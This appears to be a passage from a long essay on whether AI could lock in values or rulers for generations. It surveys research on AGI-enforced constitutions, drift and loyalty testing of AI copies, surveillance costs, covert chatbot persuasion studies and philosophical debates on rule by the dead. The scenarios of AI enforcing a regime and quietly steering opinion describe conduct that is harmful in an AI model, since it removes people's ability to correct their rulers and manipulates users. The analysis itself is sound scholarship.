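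Distrust of AI may be an underrated safeguard against the concentration of power. A general who suspects his AI systems might turn on him has good reason not to rely on them for a coup, and companies that doubt their models will deploy them more slowly. Better alignment would weaken this safeguard by giving them less reason for distrust.

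## Could AI fix today's values or rulers in place for later generations?

Even if a few people gained control of advanced AI, their subjects' descendants might outlast their rule. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. If Ana's council also fell, her grandchildren could be voting by 2130.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. This would require storing a detailed statement of the goal without error, running an institution that faithfully carries it out, and protecting that institution from disruption.

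### What counts as lock-in

They say an event locks in a feature of the world if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Human extinction is the clearest example. They worry most about value lock-in, after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as making key aspects of the future "almost impossible to change". The problem is that whether change is possible depends on who is supposed to make it. Ana's council could hold an election at any time. If it never will, its rule is locked in under the newer definition, whether or not it is under Ord's.

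A locked-in world can still change a good deal. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines either the United States or China coming to dominate the world after building aligned superintelligence. The winner's system of government might be unrecognisable a thousand years later, but which country had won could still matter enormously. He sees lock-in as a strong form of path dependence, with no sharp boundary between it and weaker forms.

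Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition of lock-in covers both a dictator's rash decree and a view that a society settles on after centuries of careful thought. Some lock-in may be desirable, such as a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation. But in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill warned that locking in today's best guesses could make unnoticed errors permanent.

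### Asking the founders

Rulers die, and their successors often want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Death may do less to end dictatorships themselves. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power for other reasons.

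Founders can leave written instructions, but these soon fail to cover new questions. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of gene editing, for example. With AGI, founders could leave behind a mind that answers such questions, either an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

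Digital storage could keep such a mind intact for a very long time. Suppose a computer compares several copies of the mind once a year and corrects each digit to match the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With eleven copies, the chance falls to about one in two billion. Real hardware is far more reliable than in this example. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but an earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would keep them on several continents and replace any it lost.

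Storing a founder's mind perfectly doesn't guarantee clear answers. If someone restarted it in 2400, it would need to learn four centuries of history before it could judge a new case, and its answer might depend on who briefed it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several copies, briefing each one differently, and letting them argue. This would remove some of the arbitrariness, but perhaps not all.

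### Servants that do not rebel

Many regimes have fallen because their own soldiers or officials turned on them or stood aside, which loyal AI systems would not do.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use such systems to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI control of the government, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in unclear cases.
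3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It regularly reloads the original to check that the working copies, which keep learning, have stayed loyal.

Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way, provided each could inspect the other's military AI well enough to trust it.

Using AI to fix values or rulers in place requires alignment, but perhaps an easier kind than AI companies need. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI of roughly human ability would be enough. A power without competitors could also use safety methods that are too slow and expensive for a company in a race. The AI's values would not have to match those of its founders exactly, since they might prefer a close match that never changed to leaving decisions to their great-grandchildren.

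The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values would stay fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values. Software doesn't age either, but people keep revising it, and old programs gradually stop working as everything around them changes.

Tests of language models provide some support for Hanson's view. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts arguing for the opposite position.

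However, these shifts came from what the models had read during a session, and a fresh session starts without any of it. The main remedy Finnveden and colleagues propose is for an institution to reset its AIs to a tested state as often as their work allows. For jobs that require years of experience, such as research, fresh copies could supervise the experienced ones and test their loyalty in simulated crises. If a few copies drifted at random, the others could outvote them.

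A vote does not help if some argument persuades every copy that hears it. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, if necessary by halting progress in philosophy, or even in technology. This might well work, but it would do serious harm to later generations, who would lose the chance to correct the founders' mistakes and any medicines not yet invented.

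Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about this part of their argument than about the other two. They think an institution could probably eliminate almost all drift if it wanted to, but they cannot rule out drift from sources nobody has thought of.

### Invasions, inventions and other shocks

Outsiders have ended many regimes, sometimes without force. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

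New technology has changed societies' values from within. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. MacAskill expects this source of change to end if civilisation reaches technological maturity, the point at which it has discovered essentially everything it ever will.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They argue that it could then keep control by preventing people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving to settle space on their own. Natural disasters would be a minor problem. Ord puts the risk that one causes extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and machines with their own energy supply could survive years of darkness after an asteroid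 impact.

Even an AI to watch each citizen might be affordable. In 2022, eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably did at least as much computation as a human brain. At that price, using software as efficient as a brain to watch one person constantly would cost $87,600 a year. Doing this for everyone would be unaffordable today, but in Ana's economy, which produces $2 million per person each year, it would take about 4% of income. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

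Most of the difficulty therefore lies in becoming dominant. Hanson finds this implausible unless one AI project suddenly gets far ahead of all the others, which he doubts will happen. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens are an exception, but such competition would come too late to help the generations living before then.

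If no single power became dominant, several could each entrench themselves at home. They would still be exposed to one another's armies and ideas, so their lock-in would be less secure, unless military technology made defence much easier than attack.

These arguments are about what is possible. Finnveden and colleagues do not predict that anyone will build such an institution, and they allow that hardly anyone may want one whose goals they couldn't later change. They also accept that most people might reach similar moral views if they reflected for long enough, which would make early events matter less. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a society willing to stagnate could achieve it. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

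They also think lock-in might not take much deliberate effort. If people stopped dying, new inventions stopped appearing, and anyone could easily give an AI any goal, the world's values might stabilize on their own.

### Rulers who stay and heirs made to order

MacAskill adds several mechanisms that give people more control over the distant future, including very long life. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A less exotic route to long life needs only medicine that stops ageing. Rulers today need some ideological motive to care what happens in three hundred years, but rulers who expected to be alive then could entrench themselves out of self-interest.

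Even if rulers died, they could choose what their successors would be like. Most new minds after AGI would probably be AIs with desires chosen by their makers, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's desires too. Whether or not people designed to be content are well off, their contentment would make the regime more secure, because a government whose subjects are certain to approve of it doesn't need secret police. MacAskill thinks this kind of regime is more likely after AGI than a dystopia in which most people secretly hate their rulers.

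Today's values could be fixed in place without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas, and moral progress may work much the same way. If American parents in 1950 had been able to choose their children's moral views, many would probably have chosen their own views on race and homosexuality. They would have done it out of love, and far fewer people would have joined the civil rights movement.

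People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A believer could become incapable of doubt, or a party member could choose unshakeable loyalty to prove her sincerity. People who aren't fanatics might do this too, because in a community that finds some opinion abhorrent, anyone who refused to become permanently immune to it might come under suspicion. If such people also lived for thousands of years and held power, the choices they made at thirty could bind everyone born afterwards.

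### First claims to space

Territory has often changed hands by conquest because attackers have eventually found ways past every defence, including castles and trenches. MacAskill suggests that star systems might instead be much easier to defend than to attack, even with the best possible technology, in which case whoever owns one could keep it indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some of their systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on who owned them first.

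That first distribution could come soon after an intelligence explosion. Sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, might take only as much energy as the sun puts out in minutes or hours. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. If star systems belonged to whoever reached them first, the groups that were most powerful in those years would end up with nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

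The mechanism depends on star systems being this easy to defend, and nobody knows whether they are. If they are, people born later would find every star system already permanently owned.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need all these technologies at the start. In MacAskill's example of what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", the leaders of a world government can initially make themselves secure for only ten years, but they use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty.

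Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of losing power in its first decade, and the risk halves in each later decade as it improves its surveillance and its AI. Its chance of lasting for ever is then

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

If the risk stays at 10%, the regime is almost certain to fall eventually.

| Decades since the regime took power | Still in power at a constant 10% risk | Still in power if the risk halves each decade |
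|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 81% |

When the risk halves, nearly nine-tenths of the regime's total chance of falling comes in its first thirty years. For anyone born after that, the chance that the regime would ever fall is only about 2.5%. So the people best placed to prevent lock-in are those alive at the start, who may still see the arrangement as temporary.

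The risk has to fall fast enough, though. If the risk in each decade were 10% divided by the number of the decade (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the regime would eventually fall, but it would have a 59% chance of lasting a thousand years. If some danger, such as an unforeseen fault in its AI, kept the risk from ever dropping below 0.1% per decade, the regime could still last roughly 10,000 years on average. A regime must eliminate almost every danger to reach escape velocity in the strict sense, but it could rule over many generations by doing much less.

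Rulers would have good reason to start entrenching their power. If a century of progress takes place in a decade, political upheaval might speed up too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed in this way, and calculate that the end of the European empires would have produced 30 newly independent states within a year. Leaders who only wanted to survive such a period might build surveillance systems and strict central controls. Finnveden and colleagues point out that making these last much longer might then take little extra effort.

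Emergency powers are risky even when the motives behind them are good. MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity makes itself safe and then spends perhaps centuries working out what a good society would be before it does anything irreversible. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to limit competition for that long might itself fix values in place. MacAskill acknowledges the paradox that preventing a thorough lock-in may require locking in a few institutions first.

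### Do the effects wash out?

Many people who think about the very long term expect the effects of most present actions to "wash out", so that the winner of a particular election or war makes no predictable difference in a million years. They often make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent.

MacAskill doubts that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and that if none did, there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those figures, the chance that it would stay empty is only about a quarter. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and anyone who cares about that already accepts that early events can have lasting effects on what civilisation is like.

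He himself estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the future were equally likely to be very good or very poor, removing a third of the variance would be like learning something that changes the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other. By this estimate, events this century would settle a great deal, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

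The figure is a personal judgement about unprecedented events, so it shouldn't carry much weight by itself. Lasting effects may also be unpredictable. We might be confident that whoever writes the first machine-enforced constitution will shape the next million years, and still have no idea which candidate would do it best.

The objection that a regime's effects eventually wash out matters less for later generations than for someone choosing between charities on a billion-year view. A regime with a steady 1% chance of falling each decade will certainly fall one day, but it has a 60% chance of lasting five hundred years, so about twenty generations could live under it.

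A related objection is that societies have always changed, so they will probably go on changing. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison assumes that some social arrangements are practically impossible to leave, and there is some reason to think they might be. Suppose each century brings a 1% chance of entering one. The chance of being in one is then 63% after a hundred centuries and over 99% after five hundred. Ten thousand years of constant change would therefore be weak evidence against such arrangements, particularly if nobody had the technology to build one.

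The past is better evidence of what people would try to do. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Many other rulers have wanted to decide what later generations believe, and were limited mainly by a lack of means.

### Entrenchment that nobody plans

Values might also narrow without anyone intending it. Language models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that this loop could entrench false or harmful beliefs. They use "lock-in" for a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while alternatives fade.

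Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of users, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each user collects evidence privately and also listens to the AI, which pools what all the users tell it. The users treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then pools their overconfident opinions, and the cycle repeats.

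The outcome depends on the number of users multiplied by how much the AI trusts each user and by how much each user trusts the AI. If the product is below 1, the echo dies away and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially while real evidence only accumulates steadily, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, for example, the product is 0.25 when both trust levels are 0.05 and 4 when both are 0.2.

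The group in this model cannot notice its mistake, because users don't talk to one another or check facts, and the AI has no knowledge of its own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that conversation, fact-checking and an AI's own knowledge could pull people away from lock-in, but they leave open how strongly.

They also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano. Each simulated person held an opinion on a controversial topic from an online debate forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising everyone's views. On all four topics tested, opinion converged near one extreme. But the simulated people were all copies of one model following instructions about how much to trust the authority, so they may have been far easier to sway than real people.

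Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations on a free ChatGPT site over about a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the researchers' main measure, variety turned downward at each of the three dates when the site updated its model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

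The loop depends on models changing people's minds in ordinary use, and newer experiments have found different effects. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

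The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the policy to only a third of its users, and the experimenters had to add economic news and suggested topics to raise this to 60%. This suggests that a company would find it hard to push a single policy without anyone noticing. The result is less reassuring about a general outlook, which could influence answers on almost any subject, or about children who grow up with one AI tutor for fifteen years.

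In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that reasoned either from strict moral rules or from overall consequences. Participants moved towards their model's way of thinking, and much of the difference between the groups remained two weeks later. The follow-up used the same twenty dilemmas, so some people may just have remembered their answers.

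A second experiment, with 274 Americans, avoided this problem by asking about eleven new policies that the models had not discussed, ranging from gun restrictions to legal euthanasia. The rule-based model strengthened people's attachment to moral rules, which made them less willing to vote for each policy. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are warier of actively causing harm, and so prefer to leave things as they are. If they are right, a popular AI with strict principles could make a society more resistant to change without favouring any party.

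Lighter contact with AI seems to have less lasting effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans gave advice on real dilemmas, most of them after talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions not to recommend anything. People who had talked to a model put more weight on personal interests than those who had only read AI-written considerations, but the difference had almost disappeared by the next task. Their values and advice also did not become detectably more alike.

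Small effects on individuals can add up when people influence one another. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or polish social media posts without changing their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed, for example towards gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies often shifted them in the same direction.

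In their model of a social network, the AI acts like an extra neighbour whom everyone hears and whose opinion never changes. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1, everyone starts at 0.5, and each AI edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. One edit then moves a post from 0.5 to 0.53. If people give 20% of the weight to their original opinion and 80% to what they read, average opinion settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large as that from a single edit. It stops there because people never entirely abandon their original views, but the next generation might start from 0.59.

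Language may also be narrowing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites evidence that stories written with a model's ideas are more alike as a group, though readers rate each one as more creative. Personalised models might help. In a simulation in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writers kept more of their variety in the long run when their models adapted more closely to each of them. But the simulation did not cover opinions, and Qiu and colleagues think personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

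Unplanned entrenchment is probably easier to reverse than an AGI-enforced constitution, because people can still retrain the models, switch to others or stop using them. Whether anyone does may depend on who runs the platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied the feature on X that asks Grok to explain a post. They found that Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones, and traced the difference to a single guideline that X had given the model. X could remove that guideline or add another whenever it wanted.

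## Does being governed by the past wrong people who are well off?

In *Rights of Man* (1791), Thomas Paine attacked the idea that the English Parliament of 1688 could bind later generations for ever, and mocked "the manuscript assumed authority of the dead". Thomas Jefferson had made a similar point in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He wrote that "one generation is to another as one independent nation to another", and calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time.

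Neither complaint depends on later generations being poor. A well-off English farmer had as much reason as a poor one to resent the Parliament of 1688.

The council members who rule Ana are alive, so she isn't quite in the position that worried Paine. Suppose, though, that the council retires in 2110 and leaves an AI to enforce a constitution that guarantees everyone a generous allowance, forbids elections and can't be amended. All twelve members are dead by 2132, when Ana's grandson Rui is born. Rui grows up even richer than Ana, under rules that nobody alive wrote or can change.

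Rui's complaint about who rules him does not depend on his being worse off than he would otherwise have been. The council's constitution has not left him worse off in that sense, because he would not exist if the council had chosen differently. Kavka's child, conceived in order to be sold into slavery, also has a complaint, even though the child would not otherwise have existed.

### Options, masters and authorship

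Rui might object that he has too few options, that he lives under a master, or that he had no part in making his laws. One of these objections can hold when another doesn't, and money remedies some of these problems better than others.

The first concerns option-freedom. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) holds that a person's overall freedom grows with the number and quality of the options open to them. Schmidt argues that people who value freedom now should also care how much of it people will have in the distant future. Germany's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2021, when it found fault with a climate law that left most of the hard emission cuts until after 2030. The judges thought this would narrow nearly every kind of freedom for people living later.

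By this measure, Rui does very well. He can live almost anywhere, study anything and stop work whenever he likes. Schmidt also holds that people are free to do something only if they are able to do it, which makes the vote seem less valuable than most people think. In a country with fifty million voters, hardly anyone is ever able to change the government alone. A ban on elections takes away each person's option to vote or stand for a seat, which is a small loss compared with a house, good health and free travel.

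If the complaint is only about options, wealth nearly removes it. Taking part in running one's country may be an option of unusually high quality, but Schmidt also assumes that extra freedom counts for more when it goes to people who have little, and Rui has a great deal.

The second objection is about domination. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to the Romans, who contrasted a free person with a slave who depended on a master's will. On Pettit's definition, someone interferes with your choice by removing one of your options, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. They dominate you if they can interfere more or less at will in your basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and managing your own affairs, even if they never do. For example, an employer who could fire you for your political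 opinions dominates you even while letting you say what you want.

Ana fits this description exactly, but Rui is a harder case because dead people cannot decide to interfere with anyone. The philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith argued in 2013 that the living dominate later generations through climate change. *Power and future people's freedom* (Beckman, 2016) disagrees, because suffering from what earlier people did is different from being subject to their capacity to interfere. Beckman allows that constitutions can dominate later generations under certain conditions. *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* (Katz, 2019) argues that it is coherent to say the living dominate posterity, but only if we change the definitions that Pettit and his fellow republican Frank Lovett use.

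The third objection is that Rui had no say in the laws he must obey, which is the idea behind the slogan "no taxation without representation". If this demand is taken literally, no law can meet it for people who are not yet born, since nobody can consult them. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, accepts this but does not conclude that the standard is mistaken, since it may be that fewer decisions are legitimate than we suppose.

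A more practical question is whether people can change the laws they inherit. No living American voted for the First Amendment, but Americans could repeal it if enough of them wanted to. Rui and his contemporaries could not repeal anything, even unanimously. This inability seems the most natural thing for him to complain about, though some philosophers think the complaint rests on a confusion.

### Can the dead rule anyone?

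In 2013 the political theorist Ludvig Beckman argued that one generation cannot exercise legal power over another that it never meets. A law applies only while the government of the day upholds it. In a passage that Gosseries quotes, Beckman writes, "Only the future can enforce the law on the future." If later people keep an old law, this is presumably because they don't want to change it.

Gosseries supports this by comparing generations with countries. France can make it a crime for its citizens to do certain things abroad, and can punish offenders when they come home or seize their houses in France while they are away. It can enforce such laws because people travel and can own property in one country while they are in another. But no one can travel through time, so today's legislators cannot arrest or try people who break their laws in 2126. For Gosseries, ruling means both laying down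 a rule and enforcing it, and the dead cannot enforce the rules they laid down.

Gosseries gives the example of an Armenian law, passed in 2021, that requires special commemorations of the Armenian genocide in 2115 and 2215. If the Armenians of 2114 decide to repeal it, nobody from 2021 can stop them. The earlier generation has left them a rule, which he considers quite different from ruling them.

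A country may have to repay money that its long-dead leaders borrowed and wasted, but the pressure to pay comes from a living foreign creditor. Gosseries thinks inherited constitutions are similar. They are hard to change because some living people want to keep them, and he sees a disagreement between the old and the young about an amendment as no different in kind from one between men and women.

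Gosseries does not find this very comforting, because earlier people can severely restrict later people without any law. Destroying an island keeps visitors away more reliably than prohibiting them from landing, and a generation that risks human extinction does far more to its successors than one that regulates the colour of their ice cream. So he doubts that we should care specifically about legal rule when other constraints can be just as restrictive.

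The two sceptics have since come to disagree. In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) says Gosseries now holds that today's decisions do govern future people. Beckman replies that imposing burdens on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them. In Beckman's view, governing depends on authority that people actually follow, which is unlikely ever to exist between generations.

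The claim that the living can always change the rules mistakenly treats the living as one person. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a despot's subjects could bring him down just by refusing to obey, since their taxes and obedience keep him in power. Pettit calls this a fallacy. Each subject would stop obeying only if she expected the others to stop too, and they may have no plan that would lead her to expect this.

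Pettit is writing about despots, but his point also applies to old constitutions. An old constitution would lose its force if everyone alive abandoned it at once. It doesn't follow that any living person or existing group can bring that about.

### Judges as go-betweens

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) answer the sceptics most directly. They argue that the dead can subject later people to their laws through living officials. They call this the Mediated Subjection View and develop it from everyday cases.

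In the 1870s, Christopher Latham Sholes introduced the QWERTY keyboard. Better layouts may exist, but so many people have learned this one that switching would be too hard. Sholes still affects what millions of people do every day, but they are not subject to his will, because he never told them what to do. So influencing later people, even in ways they cannot easily escape, is not enough to subject them to one's will.

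Patty works for a large corporation. On instructions from senior management, her line manager forbids her to use the bathroom outside scheduled breaks. Senior management has never spoken to Patty and might have trouble controlling her without the line manager's help, but she is still subject to its orders.

The US Constitution works more like Patty's company than like the keyboard. Its framers wanted to direct people who would live after them and made it hard to amend. Supreme Court justices often appeal to the framers' intentions, and the government enforces what the justices decide. More generally, one generation subjects another that it never meets when:

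1. The earlier generation tries to guide later people's behaviour through laws.
2. Later officials treat those laws as giving them reasons to act.
3. The officials have the power to make others comply, by force if necessary.

The officials may follow the old rules out of habit, to keep their jobs, or because writing a new legal system would be exhausting, even if they don't revere the founders. An individual judge is also governed by the past, because other officials would act against her if she ignored the law.

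Magaña and González-Ricoy agree with the sceptics that officials could all refuse to cooperate. But every line manager in Patty's company could refuse too, and nobody concludes that senior management has no authority. Refusing is also difficult because courts, contracts and later laws come to depend on earlier laws, so each decade of use makes a law harder to replace. Magaña and González-Ricoy mention claims that nineteenth-century patent law was still constraining new technologies in the early 2000s.

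They answer the objection that the dead cannot punish a disobedient judge by comparing the judge to a notary. The dead cannot punish a notary either, but a notary who reads out a will and carries out its instructions is still acting for the dead person. The lack of punishment makes an intermediary less reliable, but it doesn't stop her from being one.

The two sides disagree more about terminology than about facts. Gosseries grants that inherited rules are hard to change, and Magaña and González-Ricoy grant that these rules have no force unless living officials go along with them. The more useful part of the Mediated Subjection View is its claim that subjection comes in degrees. Subjection is stronger when a constitution is precise and hard to amend and judges stick to the founders' intentions, weaker when the constitution states general principles and judges let their meaning develop, and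 ends if a revolution replaces the legal system. Magaña and González-Ricoy consider even the strongest form weaker than subjection to living rulers, because the dead cannot threaten the officials they depend on.

### A constitution enforced by AI

These philosophers were writing about human judges and police officers. Applying their arguments to Rui requires combining them with Finnveden and colleagues' work on how an AGI could enforce a constitution. The conclusion is an inference that neither group draws.

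Rui's case clearly meets two of the three conditions. The council wrote its constitution to direct people like him, and the AI has more power to make him comply than any court has ever had. It is harder to say whether the case meets the remaining condition, that officials treat the law as giving them reasons. A judge can have many motives for following the law, while the AI follows it because its makers trained it to. If this doesn't count as acting for a reason, the AI is more like a lock on a door than like Patty's manager.

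I think the difference matters little here, one might say, but a defender of the Mediated Subjection View would need an argument for that.

That argument can be made. Officials' attitudes matter in the theory because they explain how instructions from the dead reach the living, and a loyal AI delivers those instructions more reliably than any judge.

The sceptics' case also looks much weaker. It depended on the living being free to change inherited rules and the dead being unable to enforce them, which Gosseries explained by saying that enforcers cannot move through time. But an AI that the council switched on in 2110 can still be at work in 2150, with the same goals and copies of itself in reserve. It can detect an offence after it happens and punish the offender. Rui cannot persuade it that the constitution is wrong, and it will not let him replace it.

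According to Magaña and González-Ricoy, Gosseries has granted that past generations could enforce their laws if they could set "intelligent time bombs", devices that respond to later events and that later people cannot reach. He dismissed the idea as too far-fetched. They reply that such devices already exist in the form of human officials. But officials can change their minds, as the armed police in Leipzig may have done in October 1989. An AI built never to change its mind is much closer to the devices Gosseries described.

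A sceptic could say that Rui's ruler is the AI, which exists in 2150, and not the dead council. Beckman's claim that only the future enforces the law on the future would then still be literally true, but it would lose most of what made it reassuring, which was that later people hold the power among themselves. Whether we call the AI or the twelve dead council members Rui's ruler affects whom he should blame, but not whether he and his neighbours can change anything.

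The sceptics' main argument stops applying only when nobody alive can overrule the AI enforcer. If the AI accepted any amendment that two-thirds of living people voted for, Rui would be in much the same position as an American today, except that the law would be enforced more diligently.

An AI that enforces the constitution may also be the present master that the domination complaint lacked. Suppose the constitution guarantees freedom of movement, and in 2150 Rui wants to move his mind into a computer on Mars. The founders never considered this, so the AI has to decide what the guarantee covers, and nobody can check its decision. This looks like unchecked power over a basic liberty. The AI could hardly interfere at will if its rules left it no choice, but few constitutions are precise enough to cover every new case.

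### The kindly master

Republican thinkers have long used the example of a slave whose master is kind. The slave may eat well, travel and never be whipped, but only because his master allows it. Pettit describes such a person as having latitude without liberty. He also mentions Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has power over her under the law and customs of their time. Even if he were entirely well disposed towards her, she would still depend on his goodwill.

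On this view, doubling Ana's allowance would not make her freer, because the council could still take it away. She would be freer if she received the same amount in a form the council could not take. Pettit supports welfare laws partly because people with resources of their own don't have to accept contracts that put them at someone else's mercy. But Ana's council controls the police and the courts, so it could take anything she owns.

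Pettit suggests testing for domination by asking whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ana might feel at ease when she passes a councillor in the street, but she would still have good reason to be careful.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny challenged this approach in a 2023 book. He argued that if other people's mere ability to interfere makes us unfree, nobody can ever be free. Your neighbours could all join forces and overpower you. A state might protect you from them, but then the state could attack you. If citizens could restrain the state, they could turn on you too, perhaps just by letting the state do as it liked.

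Pettit replies by distinguishing people who can already interfere from people who might come to have that power. The council exists, knows what it can do, and could halve Ana's allowance this afternoon. Her neighbours would first have to form a group with a shared purpose. Until they do, they put her at risk but do not dominate her, and how much she should worry depends on how likely they are to form such a group. Pettit adds that a group can dominate someone without being formally organised. If everyone else in a café is a hostile racist and knows that the others would back him up, a customer they despise is already in their power.

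He answers the point about citizens in a similar way. Drivers work together to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this does not enable them to attack cyclists together, because the rules include no plan for that. Likewise, voters can have established ways to restrain a government without having an established way to persecute one person.

The reply seems right for Ana and her neighbours. It would be less reassuring in a society where AI let millions of strangers agree on a plan within minutes, because a hostile majority that can form that quickly is nearly as dangerous as one that already exists.

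Kolodny himself thinks we object to being other people's inferiors. By Pettit's account of this view, one person is subordinate to another only if the stronger person uses or welcomes their greater power, or the weaker one responds to it with fear, gratitude or deference. Pettit points out that subordination then depends largely on attitudes. If Torvald regretted his legal power and never used it, Nora's subordination could end without any change in the law.

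By that standard, twelve modest councillors and a defiant Ana might live as equals. But Kolodny sets further conditions for people who govern, since their power is so hard to escape. They should act only for impersonal reasons, answer to citizens, obey their own rules and give everyone an equal opportunity to influence decisions. Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly required, but the council answers to nobody, so Ana has a serious complaint on his theory as well as on Pettit's.

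The two theories differ on Rui's case. Kolodny holds that only a human individual can be someone's superior. No living individual has more power over the constitution than Rui does, because nobody has any. If inferiority were the only problem, replacing the council with an unchangeable AI would be an improvement.

Perhaps it would be one in some ways, since nobody could bully Rui or expect him to be grateful. But it would have been strange to tell Paine that the dead Parliament's authority was acceptable because it bound dukes and farmers alike. Rui has a separate complaint, that he has no say in his laws, and it still stands even though he is wealthy and everyone else is equally powerless.

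### If freedom matters only for its effects

Welfarists think that only people's wellbeing matters in itself, so they can value self-government only for what it does for people's lives. Schmidt separates two reasons for valuing freedom. Welfarists accept the first, which is that freedom tends to have good effects, such as happier individuals and social progress. They reject the second, which is that people set their own ends, and respecting them means not interfering even when interference would be good for them.

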